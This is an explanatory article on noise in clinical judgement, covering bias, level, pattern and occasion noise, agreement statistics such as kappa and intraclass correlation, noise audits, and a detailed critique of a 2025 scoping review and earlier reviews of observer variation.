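# Noise in medical decision-making: how clinicians' judgements of the same case differ

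## What noise in medical judgement is and how it is measured

In the study of professional judgement, noise means unwanted variability in judgements that should be the same. In medicine, it makes a patient's diagnosis or treatment depend partly on which clinician sees them and when. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, illustrate it with a story from an earlier article by Mullins and Coughlan. Two men waiting at a cardiology clinic discover that they have both come about chest pain during the working day. When they meet again after their appointments, one has learned that he strained a muscle. The other has a referral for an angiogram, an X-ray examination in which a doctor threads a thin tube into an artery and injects dye to see whether the vessels of the heart have narrowed.

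If the two men brought the same facts to the clinic, it is hard to defend both decisions. But real patients with the same complaint differ in age, family history and electrocardiogram results, and these differences may explain why their care differs. Anyone who wants to measure noise has to make sure that the clinicians are judging the same case.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the decision researcher Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised this sense of "noise" in their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, which takes its examples from courts, insurance companies and hospitals. By then, medical researchers had been measuring the same thing for decades under older names, such as observer variation. The book gave them a common vocabulary and a few equations for adding up the different kinds of variability.

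### Judgement, bias and noise

Kahneman told UBS that a judgement is like a measurement, in that somebody assigns a value to an object on a scale. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), an article that explains the book to cancer specialists, describes the human mind as the measuring instrument. The scale can run from 0 to 100, as when a doctor puts a patient's chance of heart disease at 40%, or have only two points, as when a doctor chooses between referral and reassurance.

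Some of these readings have a true value. Dlugos and colleagues call such judgements predictive and distinguish them from evaluative judgements, such as choosing a sentence for a crime, which have no true value. Even a predictive judgement can be impossible to check. For example, once a patient has had an operation, nobody can find out how they would have done on tablets.

Every measurement contains some error, which the book divides into bias and noise. Bias is the average error of a set of judgements, and noise is the variability of those errors. An exercise from the book, reprinted in Character Lab's *Noise*, shows the difference. A person starts a phone's stopwatch, looks away, and presses the lap button five times at what seem to be ten-second intervals. Suppose the laps are 9.1, 9.4, 8.8, 9.3 and 9.4 seconds. Their average is 9.2, so the bias is minus 0.8 seconds, meaning that the person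 presses too early on average. The noise is the variation among the laps, which occurs even though the person is trying to do the same thing each time.

The same distinction applies to a group. Wahid and colleagues use the example of contouring, in which a radiation oncologist outlines a tumour on a scan to mark where the radiation should go. If three oncologists all draw the outline too small in the same place, they share a bias. If one draws it too large and the others leave out different parts of the tumour, the outlines are noisy, even if their average fits the tumour perfectly.

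Kahneman warned UBS that "bias" has two meanings. A psychological bias is a mechanism in the mind, while the bias in the equations is an average error. Wahid and colleagues point out that a psychological bias produces statistical bias if people share it and noise if they don't. If most doctors underestimate the risk of heart disease in women, their errors run in the same direction and produce statistical bias. If each doctor overrates whichever diagnosis he or she last missed, the errors run in different directions and produce noise.

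Not all variability in judgement is unwanted. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman told Nesterak that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical, and that a team of people with different expertise ought to come up with different partial judgements. His concern was with organisations that need to speak with one voice, and with people who do interchangeable jobs in them, such as the physicians of one emergency department. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives a doctor's diagnosis as the obvious example of a judgement where variability is unwelcome. If two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong.

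Noise is easier to identify in diagnosis than in treatment, though two doctors who seem to disagree on a diagnosis may only be using a broader and a narrower name for the same disease. Two men with the same early prostate cancer may reasonably receive different care, one choosing surgery and the other regular monitoring, because they weigh the side effects differently. Such variability is part of good care. The same amount of variability is noise if the choices depend mainly on the doctors' preferences and very little on the patients' wishes. No statistic can distinguish these two cases, so someone must argue, separately from the measurement, that the judgements should have matched.

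### How the errors add up

The first of the book's equations links the two kinds of error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each judgement and the right answer. Bias is the average of the same differences, unsquared and with their plus and minus signs kept. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, which is roughly their typical distance from their own average. The mean squared error equals bias² plus noise². Kahneman called this equation "completely trivial" in his conversation with Nesterak, and mathematically it is, but people tend to miss that reducing noise² by a given amount improves accuracy exactly as much as reducing bias² by that amount. Reducing noise therefore improves accuracy even when the judgements are already right on average.

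System noise is all the noise among the clinicians of one institution or profession who judge the same cases. Two further equations divide it up:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

In *Noise*, a short summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein explain the components of noise using two judges who each sentence the same ten offenders. Judge A is tougher on average than Judge B. This difference in averages is level noise, and its medical equivalent is a doctor who admits more patients than a colleague does. The judges would also differ in how they ranked the ten offenders from most to least deserving of punishment. Judge A goes easier on some kinds of offence, and Judge B is less lenient than usual when the victim was vulnerable. Such differences in response to particular cases, which remain after accounting for each judge's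 average level, are pattern noise.

Part of pattern noise is stable, and part, called occasion noise, varies from one occasion to another. Dlugos and colleagues extend the chest pain example to show both. Suppose one doctor saw both men. He once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer and has since sent every farmer with chest pain for an angiogram. The first man is a farmer, so the doctor sent him for one too. This is stable pattern noise because the doctor would do the same next week, while a colleague without that memory would not. The second man came in at the end of a clinic that was running late, and the doctor quickly settled on a muscle strain. This is occasion noise because he might have looked further on another day.

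### Three doctors and three patients

An invented example shows how to calculate the components from a set of numbers. Three doctors, A, B and C, each estimate the percentage chance that each of three patients has heart disease.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Doctor B | 30 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| Doctor C | 20 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
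| Patient's average | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The right-hand column shows that doctors A, B and C average 30, 50 and 40. The overall average is 40, so A is 10 points below it, B is 10 points above it, and C is equal to it. The average of the squared deviations, (100 + 100 + 0) / 3 = 66.7, is the level variance. Its square root, 8.2 percentage points, is the level noise.

If the doctors differed only in level, each doctor's estimates would stay a constant distance from the patients' averages of 20, 40 and 60. Doctor A is 10 points below the average for every patient, so A's estimates differ from the expected ones by 0 each time. Doctor B is 10 points high on average, so the expected estimates are 30, 50 and 70. B's actual estimates are 30, 40 and 80, which differ from these by 0, −10 and +10. Doctor C's expected estimates are 20, 40 and 60, and the actual ones are 20, 50 and 50, which gives differences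 of 0, +10 and −10. The pattern variance is the average of the squared differences over all nine judgements, 400 / 9 = 44.4. The pattern noise is its square root, 6.7 points.

System noise can be worked out without any of this, from the spread of the three estimates for each patient. The variance is 66.7 for patient 1, 66.7 for patient 2 and 200 for patient 3. The average of the three is 111.1, which is 66.7 + 44.4, as the equation requires. In points, system noise comes to 10.5. (All these figures divide by the number of judgements, which treats the three doctors as the whole department. A researcher who had sampled three doctors from a large hospital, and wanted to estimate the noise among all of them, would use somewhat different divisors.)

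Measuring bias, unlike measuring noise, requires knowing the right answers. Suppose the true chances in the three cases are 15%, 35% and 55%. Doctor A is then 5 points too low every time, doctor B is too high by 15, 5 and 25 points, and doctor C is off by +5, +15 and −5. The nine errors average +5, so the bias is 5 points. Their squares average 136.1, which is the squared bias (5² = 25) plus 111.1 from noise. Noise therefore accounts for more than four fifths of the squared error in this small clinic.

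The sum works out here because the average error happens to be 5 points for every patient. If the doctors as a group overestimated for one patient and underestimated for another, one would have to square each patient's average error and then average the squares. Otherwise the two biases would cancel in the calculation.

Because each doctor judged each patient only once, the pattern variance of 44.4 can't be divided any further. Doctor C's estimate of 50 for patient 2 may reflect a settled view about patients of that kind, or C may have been tired. To help separate these explanations, the same doctors could estimate the same patients again, after long enough to have forgotten their first answers. Any difference between a doctor's two estimates for one patient must come from the occasion, and half the average squared difference estimates the occasion variance. If the two estimates typically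 differed by about 6 points, with an average squared difference of 40, the occasion variance would be about 20, leaving roughly 24 as stable pattern variance. Timing also matters, because a doctor who judges all the cases in one bad-tempered session may be stricter with every patient that day, which will look like level noise in the table.

Most real data sets contain only one round of judgements. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), an analysis of physicians' gradings of AI answers to health questions, left 81.8% of the variance in a remainder of this type, which combines stable reactions to particular cases with occasion noise. The analysis suggests that occasion noise may make up a substantial part of the remainder, since the same physician might grade the same case differently a second time, but measuring its share would require repeat gradings. The wording of such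 studies can also mislead, because some writers, including Sibony and Sunstein in their summary, use "pattern noise" for the stable part alone.

Studies also use different formulas, so two that both report "pattern noise" may not have measured the same quantity. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, use the same kind of table, with people as rows and cases as columns, and also calculate level noise as the standard deviation of the people's averages. But they first calculate pattern noise as the standard deviation of the *cases'* averages. Applied to the three doctors, that formula gives 16.3 points instead of 6.7, mostly because patient 3 looks sicker than patient 1. The result would stay well above zero even if the doctors agreed about every patient. Kejriwal and colleagues notice this problem and propose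 a modified formula.

### Why the errors do not cancel

Random errors matter even when they average to zero, although people often assume otherwise. If some doctors refer too many patients and others too few, the hospital's overall referral rate may be about right, but individual patients are still misjudged. In the example, doctor C's estimate is 5 points too high for patient 1 and 5 points too low for patient 3. The average error is zero, but both estimates are 5 points out. Squaring the errors before averaging them stops them from cancelling out.

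Dlugos and colleagues give the example of coronary angiography, for which referral rates vary widely. The overall rate may look appropriate even though some patients undergo an invasive test they did not need and others miss one they did. Suppose the clinic refers every patient with an estimated chance of 40% or more for an angiogram. Patient 2's true chance is 35%, so the patient should not be referred. Doctor A's estimate of 30% leads to the right decision, but the estimates of 40% and 50% from Doctors B and C lead to an unnecessary angiogram. Averaging several doctors' estimates for the same patient reduces noise because their errors cancel, but in ordinary practice each patient gets only one doctor's judgement.

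The error equation's limits as a description of harm matter more in medicine than in, say, sales forecasting. Because the equation squares errors, it treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad, but a missed heart attack is worse than an unnecessary scan.

Reducing noise is sure to reduce error only if the bias stays the same, and in yes-or-no decisions, pushing everyone towards the same answer changes the bias too. Suppose a patient needs referral and four out of ten doctors would refer. If a referral counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the equation still holds. Bias² is 0.36, noise² is 0.24, and their sum, the mean squared error, is 0.6 because six of the ten doctors are wrong. If the department then removes the noise by making everyone follow the majority, all ten doctors miss the case. Noise falls to zero, but bias² and the mean squared error both rise to 1.

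### Measures of agreement

Medical studies usually report how far clinicians agree, using a handful of statistics, and seldom report noise in percentage points. Inter-rater agreement is how far different clinicians agree on the same cases. Intra-rater agreement is how far one clinician agrees with their own earlier judgement of the same case.

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two clinicians give the same answer. With more than two clinicians, researchers can average it over all the pairs. Percentage agreement can make clinicians look much more consistent than they are, because two people choosing from a short list of answers will often agree by chance. Two doctors who each flipped a coin to decide between "disease" and "no disease" would agree about half the time.

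Kappa is an attempt to allow for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement the two doctors would reach if each kept their own rate of positive diagnoses but assigned diagnoses at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A negative kappa means the doctors agree less often than expected by chance.

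The correction can change the result considerably. For example, a pair of doctors at each of two clinics might both examine the same 100 patients and agree on 90 of them. Each doctor calls half the patients positive at one clinic, but only 10% at the other.

| | Each doctor calls 50% positive | Each doctor calls 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Both say positive | 45 | 5 |
| Only one says positive | 10 | 10 |
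| Both say negative | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the first clinic, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for the positives plus 0.5 × 0.5 for the negatives, or 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. In the second clinic, chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 plus 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Common rules of thumb label the first kappa "substantial" and the second "moderate", although agreement is 90% in both clinics.

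This is partly a flaw in kappa. Kappas from clinics with very different rates of disease are not comparable, and a low kappa for a rare condition does not necessarily mean that the doctors were careless. But the lower figure also reflects real disagreement about who has the disease. In the second clinic, the two doctors agreed on only 5 of the 15 patients whom at least one of them called positive, compared with 45 of 55 in the first. When a disease is rare, percentage agreement can be high almost entirely because the doctors agree on healthy people whom nobody would have got wrong. It helps to see the percentage, the kappa and the rate of positive diagnoses together.

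Unweighted kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. On a scale such as "mild, moderate, severe", it makes no distinction between two doctors who choose "mild" and "moderate" and two who choose "mild" and "severe". Weighted versions give partial credit when the ratings are close.

For numerical judgements, such as the three doctors' estimates, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation coefficient. It estimates the share of the total variation in the judgements that comes from real differences between the patients. In the three-doctor table, the variance of the patients' averages is 266.7 and the system noise variance is 111.1, so the patients' share of the total is 266.7 / 377.8, or 0.71. The standard formulas adjust for the small samples of doctors and patients and give a slightly lower figure, 0.69.

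Some versions of this coefficient measure *absolute agreement*, which counts every gap between the doctors, while others measure *consistency*, which ignores differences in the doctors' average levels. The same nine numbers give 0.69 for absolute agreement and 0.79 for consistency. A study that reports only the consistency version leaves out level noise, so a department in which one doctor always goes 20 points higher than another could still get a perfect score.

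Like kappa, the coefficient depends on which patients are in the study. If the doctors disagreed as much as they do in the table, but the patients were more alike, with averages of 35, 40 and 45, the noise would still be 10.5 points. The patients' share of the variance, however, would drop from 0.71 to 0.13. A low coefficient can therefore result from either noisy doctors or similar patients.

These statistics do not correspond one to one with the components of noise. Dlugos and colleagues equate level noise with inter-rater reliability and pattern noise with intra-rater reliability, but this does not fit the book's definitions. Poor inter-rater agreement can come from any of the components. Two doctors can disagree about a patient because one is generally more cautious, because they react differently to this particular patient, or because one of them was in a hurry. Intra-rater agreement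 covers only part of pattern noise. A doctor who always refers farmers will agree perfectly with his own earlier judgements and still add to the department's stable pattern noise.

### The noise audit

A noise audit is a study in which many professionals independently judge the same cases to measure the noise in their judgements. The book sets out a procedure in an appendix, and The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* summarises how it begins. The organisation first assembles a team of experts in the kind of judgement under study, a project manager, the people whose judgements the audit will cover, and a sponsor who is accountable for the quality of those judgements. The experts then write a set of cases that resemble the real work, which The Uncertainty Project describes as the most crucial step. If all the cases are borderline, the audit will find more noise than the department produces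 in an ordinary week, and if all are textbook cases, it will find almost none.

Kahneman told Nesterak that the question in a noise audit has to be very precise, so that participants can answer it with a dollar figure or another definite value. For a case of chest pain, doctors might estimate the percentage chance of heart disease and choose between discharge, further tests and admission. "How worried are you about this patient?" would be too vague, because two equally worried doctors may answer "fairly" and "very", and the audit would then partly measure how people use words.

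Participants in an audit must answer alone. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that a case conference, where colleagues meet to discuss a particular problem, would in principle be an ideal setting for an audit. In practice, one person usually prepares the case and gives the others something to agree with, so their disagreement stays hidden. He suggested that everyone study the material and commit to a judgement before meeting to compare answers. Wahid and colleagues suggest a version for radiation oncology, in which a department would regularly measure how much its clinicians' contours of the same tumours differ.

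The team then arranges the answers in a table like the one for the three doctors and calculates the components. This is possible because every clinician in the audit judges every case. In ordinary practice, a patient normally sees one doctor, so most cells of the table stay empty. For an audience unfamiliar with statistics, the team can also report the average gap between the judgements of two clinicians picked at random, which is 15.6 points for the three doctors.

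The book also recommends asking the organisation's leaders beforehand how much noise they expect. In the best-known audit, of underwriters at an insurance company, Kahneman and his colleagues found that executives expected the underwriters' figures for the same customer to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%. At an investment firm that Sibony described to McKinsey Quarterly, analysts valued one company from the same set of accounts, and any two valuations differed by 44% on average. Neither study was of doctors, but the results suggest that the people who run an organisation are poor judges of its noise, and that it is worth measuring.

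A hospital can measure noise without knowing the right answer to any of the cases. An error is a judgement minus the true value, and the spread of the errors doesn't depend on the true value because it is the same for every doctor judging a given patient. The three estimates for patient 1 were 10, 30 and 20. If the true value is 15, the errors are −5, +15 and +5. If it is 70, they are −60, −40 and −50, which are spread just as widely. Sibony and Sunstein compare judgements to shots at a target, and someone looking at the back of the target, where the bullseye doesn't show, could still see how widely the shots had scattered.

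A study of accuracy needs a reference diagnosis, which is the answer it treats as correct. In medicine this often comes from a panel of experts whose own judgements may be noisy, so it is very convenient that an audit can measure noise without one. The audit also gives a minimum for the error, because bias² is never negative and so the mean squared error for a set of cases can't be smaller than noise². It can't give a maximum. If all three doctors had given patient 1 a 20% chance of heart disease and the true figure was 70%, the audit would have found no noise in their judgements of that patient, even though each was 50 percentage points too low.

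## The names the problem goes by, and what reviews have found

Medical researchers were running studies much like noise audits long before the term existed. In the 1940s, radiologists compared several doctors' readings of the same chest X-rays and called the differences "observer error". Physicians later ran similar tests on the signs that doctors look and listen for at the bedside, and some urged their colleagues to stop teaching any sign that proved unreliable. By the mid-1980s there were enough of these studies for a journal to publish a bibliography. *Statistical methods for assessing observer variability in clinical measures*, published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1992, still used the old vocabulary, 29 years before Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book.

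Different branches of medicine use different terms for noise. *Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* (2025), a short perspective in the journal *Critical Care*, describes noise as widely observed in medicine and cites three works in support, on paediatricians treating sore throats, kidney specialists examining urine under a microscope, and radiologists interpreting X-rays. Their titles refer to "variability", "interobserver reliability" and "error and variation" but never to "noise", so a search for that word alone could easily miss all three.

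The table matches the main names to the components of noise. The dates show roughly when each name was in common use among the people listed.

| Name | Who uses it, and since when | What it measures | Component of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer variation, observer error | Radiologists, pathologists and physicians, since the 1940s | Differences between readings of the same scan, slide or patient | All components together when readers differ; occasion noise when one reader reads twice |
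| Inter-rater reliability or agreement | Psychologists, psychiatrists and rehabilitation researchers, since the 1960s | How far different clinicians agree on the same cases | Level, stable pattern and occasion noise together |
| Intra-rater reliability or agreement | The same groups, since the 1960s | How far one clinician agrees with their own earlier judgement of the same case | Occasion noise |
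| Diagnostic discordance | Pathologists and researchers who study second opinions, by the 1990s | How often a second diagnosis differs from the first | All components together, plus the effect of any new information |
| Practice variation | Health-services researchers, since the 1930s | Differences in care between doctors, hospitals or regions | Mainly level noise, mixed with real differences between patients |
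| Unwarranted variation | Health-services researchers, since about 2000 | Practice variation that illness, evidence and patients' preferences do not explain | Mainly level noise |
| Practice style | Health economists and health-services researchers, since the 1980s | A doctor's habitual way of treating patients | Level noise, or stable pattern noise if the habit affects only some patients |
| Decision fatigue | Psychologists, and medical researchers since the 2010s | Changes in a doctor's decisions after making many others | A cause of occasion noise |
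| Case specificity | Medical educators, since the late 1970s | How poorly a clinician's performance on one case predicts performance on another | Overlaps with pattern noise |

### Where the names do not match

Inter-rater disagreement combines all the components of noise, so it can hide what kind of problem a department has. For example, two doctors in each of two hypothetical departments estimate the percentage chance that two patients have heart disease.

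| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Doctor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, Doctor P | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Department 1, Doctor Q | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Department 2, Doctor R | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Department 2, Doctor S | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In both departments the doctors are 20 points apart on each patient, so a study that reported only the average gap would give the departments the same score. But P and Q differ in level, since Q's judgement is 20 points higher each time. R and S have the same average, so they have no level noise and differ only in how they respond to the two patients. Showing P and Q their averages might bring them closer together, but R and S would learn nothing from theirs. Finding out how much of the gap between R and S is occasion noise would require a second round of judgements.

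"Reliability" and "agreement" also have different technical meanings, though many writers use them interchangeably. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* (2026), a study of how experts judge people's capacity for work, defines reliability as how well raters can tell claimants apart despite measurement error. Agreement is the absolute difference between their ratings, which matters more to a claimant whose benefit depends on the exact figure.

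Practice variation matches noise less well, because researchers measure it from records of different patients. Suppose two doctors each admit 30 of the next 100 people who come to them with chest pain. Their admission rates show no practice variation. Yet if both had seen the same 100 people, they might have picked largely different groups of 30, which would be pattern noise. Practice variation can also occur without noise, as when one doctor works in a town with many elderly people and admits more patients for good reason. The term "unwarranted variation", which the American health researcher John Wennberg made popular, excludes that difference by definition, but researchers still have to work out from the records how much of the variation is explained by patients' illnesses and preferences.

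Decision fatigue is a proposed cause of noise, and an audit can miss it entirely. If every doctor in a clinic prescribes more antibiotics late in the day, a patient's treatment depends on the hour of the appointment. But two doctors who judge the same cases at five o'clock will still agree, because both have become more likely to prescribe. A researcher would have to give the same doctors the same cases at different times of day to find the effect.

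Medical educators noticed in examinations that a student who handles one case well may handle the next one badly, and named this case specificity. It resembles pattern noise because it depends on the combination of person and case, but educators usually measure it with marks, and two students who both fail a case may have given entirely different wrong answers. *Effects of live and video simulation on clinical reasoning performance and reflection* describes related work on context, which means features of a consultation that doctors do not typically use to establish the diagnosis, such as interruptions, a frustrated patient or a language barrier. When an interruption changes a doctor's diagnosis of the same illness, the change is occasion noise.

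Noise can be predictable, although Dlugos and colleagues define it as unwanted *random* variability and the *Critical Care* perspective calls it random error. A doctor who always admits more patients than her colleagues is predictable, and so is one who always sends farmers for an angiogram. The perspective describes level noise and stable pattern noise as systematic differences between clinicians. Of the types of noise, it calls only occasion noise random. The combined effect of the systematic differences seems random mainly to the patient, who usually has no say in which doctor is on duty. Nordgaard (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, attributes doctors' disagreement over written cases to systematic differences in interpretation and not to random error, but this disagreement still counts as noise in the book's sense.

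### How the word came into medicine

The new vocabulary reached doctors mainly through commentaries. Cormac Mullins, a specialist in pain medicine, and JJ Coughlan, a cardiologist, had already written about poor decisions as medical error. In an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, they recommended shorter shifts, checklists, guidelines and algorithms to prevent it. In 2022, after the book appeared, they published the article containing the story of the two men with chest pain. In its subtitle they asked whether noise was "a silent epidemic". According to Dlugos and colleagues, the remedies they proposed again included guidelines and algorithms, along with independent second opinions.

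Their main example of success came from orthopaedic surgery in Britain's National Health Service. The Getting It Right First Time project found that orthopaedic practice varied widely, and proposed national registries and clear guidelines. Afterwards, patients spent less time in hospital and surgeons performed fewer inappropriate operations. These improvements are weak evidence about noise, because if every surgeon discharged patients a day earlier, the average stay would fall but the differences between surgeons would remain the same.

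The same year, *Exploring decision making 'noise' when interpreting the electrocardiogram* (Peace, Al-Zaiti and colleagues, 2022) brought the word into cardiology. The commentary discusses the decision to activate the catheterisation laboratory, where a team can open a blocked artery after a heart attack. Doctors often base that decision on an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The commentary lists many likely sources of variability, including uneven training, tiredness, the order in which information arrives and a tendency to go along with the computer's diagnosis. It also lists filter settings, misplaced leads and electrical interference, but these belong in a different category because they change the tracing, so that two doctors assessing the same heart may be judging different evidence.

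Later commentaries brought bias and noise to a wider medical audience. *Making better clinical decisions* (Ng, Goh and colleagues, 2025) presented both to practising doctors as things they could learn to recognise and reduce. Noise is harder than bias for doctors to recognise in their own judgements. They may notice that they are tired, but they cannot tell how their average judgement compares with their colleagues' until somebody collects the colleagues' judgements.

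*Clinical “noise” in medicine* (Thomas, 2025) quotes at length from a column on the subject by the medical editor Kamran Abbasi. Abbasi begins much as the book does, with darts scattered around a bullseye and a distinction between noise and bias. He then says that "a central objective of health care should be to reduce variations in care", which is too broad, since some variation reflects what patients want. Later he uses "noise" to mean the mass of poor health advice on social media. Thomas, who writes a blog for women with heart disease, applies the word more loosely still, to a university poster that advertised a "Women in Math" event with photographs of four men. Used this way, it means roughly "distraction", which no audit could measure.

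*Human judgment error in the intensive care unit* is the most exact of these pieces, and it includes some data. In its pilot, 20 intensive-care clinicians estimated, from 0% to 100%, the probability that each patient in a series would die. The clinicians differed over the same patients, which is system noise, and some gave higher estimates than others on average, which is level noise. The third case was repeated as the 51st without the clinicians' knowledge, and their two answers did not always match. The pilot can show that this occasion noise exists, but a single repeated case gives little indication of its usual size, because answers about another patient might have been much steadier.

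Some writers have concluded that medicine has barely started on the problem. *The logic of medical reasoning* (2025) contrasts fairly successful efforts against bias with much weaker progress against noise, and notes that PubMed, the main index of medical research, lists only one reference to the work on noise that the paper cites. That count measures how far the vocabulary has spread, so it can miss attempts to reduce noise that didn't use the term, such as a hospital giving its radiologists a shared scoring system in 1995.

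### The 2025 scoping review

The review by Dlugos and colleagues, a team based mainly in Toronto, is the fullest attempt to gather the medical evidence under the new name. It is a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad subject and usually does not calculate one overall result. In late 2023 the team searched PubMed for "noise" or "random variability" in combination with "medical decision making" and found 2,082 records. They removed three duplicates, screened the titles and abstracts of the other 2,079, and read 33 papers in full. They included 11 of these and three more from the reference lists of other papers, for a total of 14.

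Two members of the team then matched each study to the book's categories, but the review gives no figure for how often they agreed. They coded eight studies as showing level noise, seven pattern noise and four system noise. Of the seven pattern noise studies, they labelled five "stable" and three "occasion", with one study given both labels.

The review's title states that noise "is known by other names", but the only other name its search used was "random variability". The search therefore missed, for example, *Inter-rater agreement in evaluation of disability* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017), a review of 23 studies of professionals assessing whether people can work. Its abstract contains neither "noise" nor "random variability", but its index terms include "Observer Variation", a standard heading that lets researchers find such work whatever terms it uses. Dlugos and colleagues excluded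 systematic reviews from their final set but looked through those reviews' references, so a search on that heading could have led them to many more studies.

The word they did search for, "noise", brings in a lot of irrelevant material because in medical journals it can also mean alarms on a ward or graininess in a scan. This may help explain why the team rejected 98% of the records on title and abstract alone. They took the small number of records that remained as a sign that little research exists, but it is at least as likely that the research exists under the names they left out.

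One of the 14 studies, a 1992 French survey by Figon and colleagues, seems to have been included because it uses "noise" in a different sense. It examines whether doctors can pick out pertinent information from "background noise", meaning irrelevant detail. The review codes it as stable pattern noise, but irrelevant detail doesn't necessarily make doctors disagree, because it could mislead them all in the same way.

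Dlugos and colleagues say in their review that none of the 14 included studies discussed noise directly. But one of the 14, a commentary on electrocardiograms by Peace and colleagues, has "noise" in its title and keywords. Peace and colleagues also call it a "commentary paper", while the review's rules exclude opinion pieces. The mistake also affects the review's account of what causes noise, most of which rests on this one commentary. Dlugos and colleagues cite it for the order of information, stress and time pressure, decision fatigue, and the fear of making one kind of error more than another. Peace and colleagues offered such factors as likely contributors, but a reader of the review could easily take them for findings. Both papers also list poor inter-rater and intra-rater reliability among the causes of noise, which is circular because these are ways of measuring it.

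A deeper problem is that the review's coding contradicts its own table of definitions, which follows the book. The review equates level noise with inter-rater reliability and pattern noise with intra-rater reliability. For example, it codes as level noise the disagreement in a survey by Roy and colleagues, who asked neurosurgeons how they would manage aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries. In at least a third of the cases, 10% or more of the respondents disagreed with the majority. This might be level noise if the same few surgeons were always more cautious, but it would be pattern noise if different surgeons dissented each time. The share of dissenters in each case is not enough to tell which it was.

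The review codes the variation in a critical care study by Elstein and colleagues as stable pattern noise, which is close to the opposite of the right label. It reports that some physicians ordered many interventions and others few, "regardless of the content of the case", which is the textbook description of level noise.

The label "system noise" does not follow the definitions either. System noise consists of level noise and pattern noise, so any study that shows one of them shows some system noise. Yet the commentary by Peace and colleagues received the labels for level, stable pattern and occasion noise but not the one for system noise. Two other studies received only the system noise label.

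Those two studies compared types of hospital. Pollack and colleagues found higher death rates in the children's intensive-care units of teaching hospitals, after adjusting for how ill the children were, and suggested that the presence of doctors in training might explain it. Chamberlain and colleagues found that emergency departments with doctors in training were less effective at deciding which children needed admission. Neither study had several clinicians judge the same child. A difference in average performance between two groups of hospitals also does not show how much the doctors within each hospital disagree, because they could all agree and still be wrong.

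The same objection applies to studies of accuracy. Ebell and colleagues reported that physicians' estimates of who would survive resuscitation in hospital were only weakly related to who survived. This could be due to noise, a shared but useless rule of thumb, or the unpredictability of cardiac arrest. The trial of distractions in the operating room, which the review codes as occasion noise, comes closer to measuring noise because it compared the same trainees with and without interruptions. But if interruptions make everyone's decisions worse in the same way, part of what the trial measured is bias.

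The review also grades the quality of each study, but the grades do not suit its subject. Ten of the 14 studies are at level IV, its category for surveys, questionnaires, case series and commentaries. This ranking makes sense for testing whether a drug works, where a survey of doctors' opinions is poor evidence, but a survey that gives many doctors the same cases is close to the ideal design for measuring noise. The review gives a IV to the study by Rutkow and colleagues, in which surgeons judged the same written cases twice, although it is the nearest thing to a noise audit among the 14. It gives a III to the comparison of emergency departments by Chamberlain and colleagues.

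With these corrections, the review supports only a modest claim about how common noise is. It shows that clinicians in several specialties have disagreed with one another, and in at least one survey with themselves, by enough to change a patient's treatment. It gives no pooled rate, and none could be calculated from outcomes as different as reversed opinions, deaths, prescriptions and unsafe decisions. Eight of the 14 studies are labelled "level noise", but this does not mean that level noise affects 57% of medical decisions or is more common than pattern noise. The team looked for papers that described noise, so a study in which doctors agreed almost perfectly was unlikely to be included. They call their findings "highly generalizable" because the studies come from so many specialties, but most of those specialties are represented by one or two papers.

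### Reviews under the older names

A review of a single kind of judgement can be more informative. Barth and colleagues reviewed how far healthcare professionals agree when they assess whether someone is fit to work, a judgement on which disability benefits often depend. They searched three databases up to March 2016, in all languages, and screened 4,562 references. They included 23 studies from 12 countries, which is nine more studies than Dlugos and colleagues found for the whole of medicine.

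Sixteen of the studies took place in insurance settings, where medical experts assessed real claimants, actors playing claimants, or written cases. Median reliability among the experts was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Barth and colleagues rated reliability as poor in six of these studies and excellent in only two. In the other seven studies, which took place in research settings, median reliability was 0.76, and five were rated excellent.

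The gap between the medians of 0.45 and 0.76 is not a reliable measure of how much noise insurance work adds. In insurance settings the experts must also apply legal standards about what work a person can reasonably do, so they may agree about a claimant's back problem and still disagree about the benefit. The medians also mix kappas with intraclass correlation coefficients. Claimants may have been more alike in some studies than in others, and greater similarity tends to lower both statistics.

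Barth and colleagues also found higher reliability where a standardised instrument, such as a fixed questionnaire or rating form, guided the assessment. Chance alone would rarely produce an association this large (P = 0.006), but it came from comparing different studies, and those that used an instrument may have differed in other ways. They concluded only that standardising the process could improve reliability. Even for this single task, the studies were too different to pool statistically, so they reported medians and ranges.

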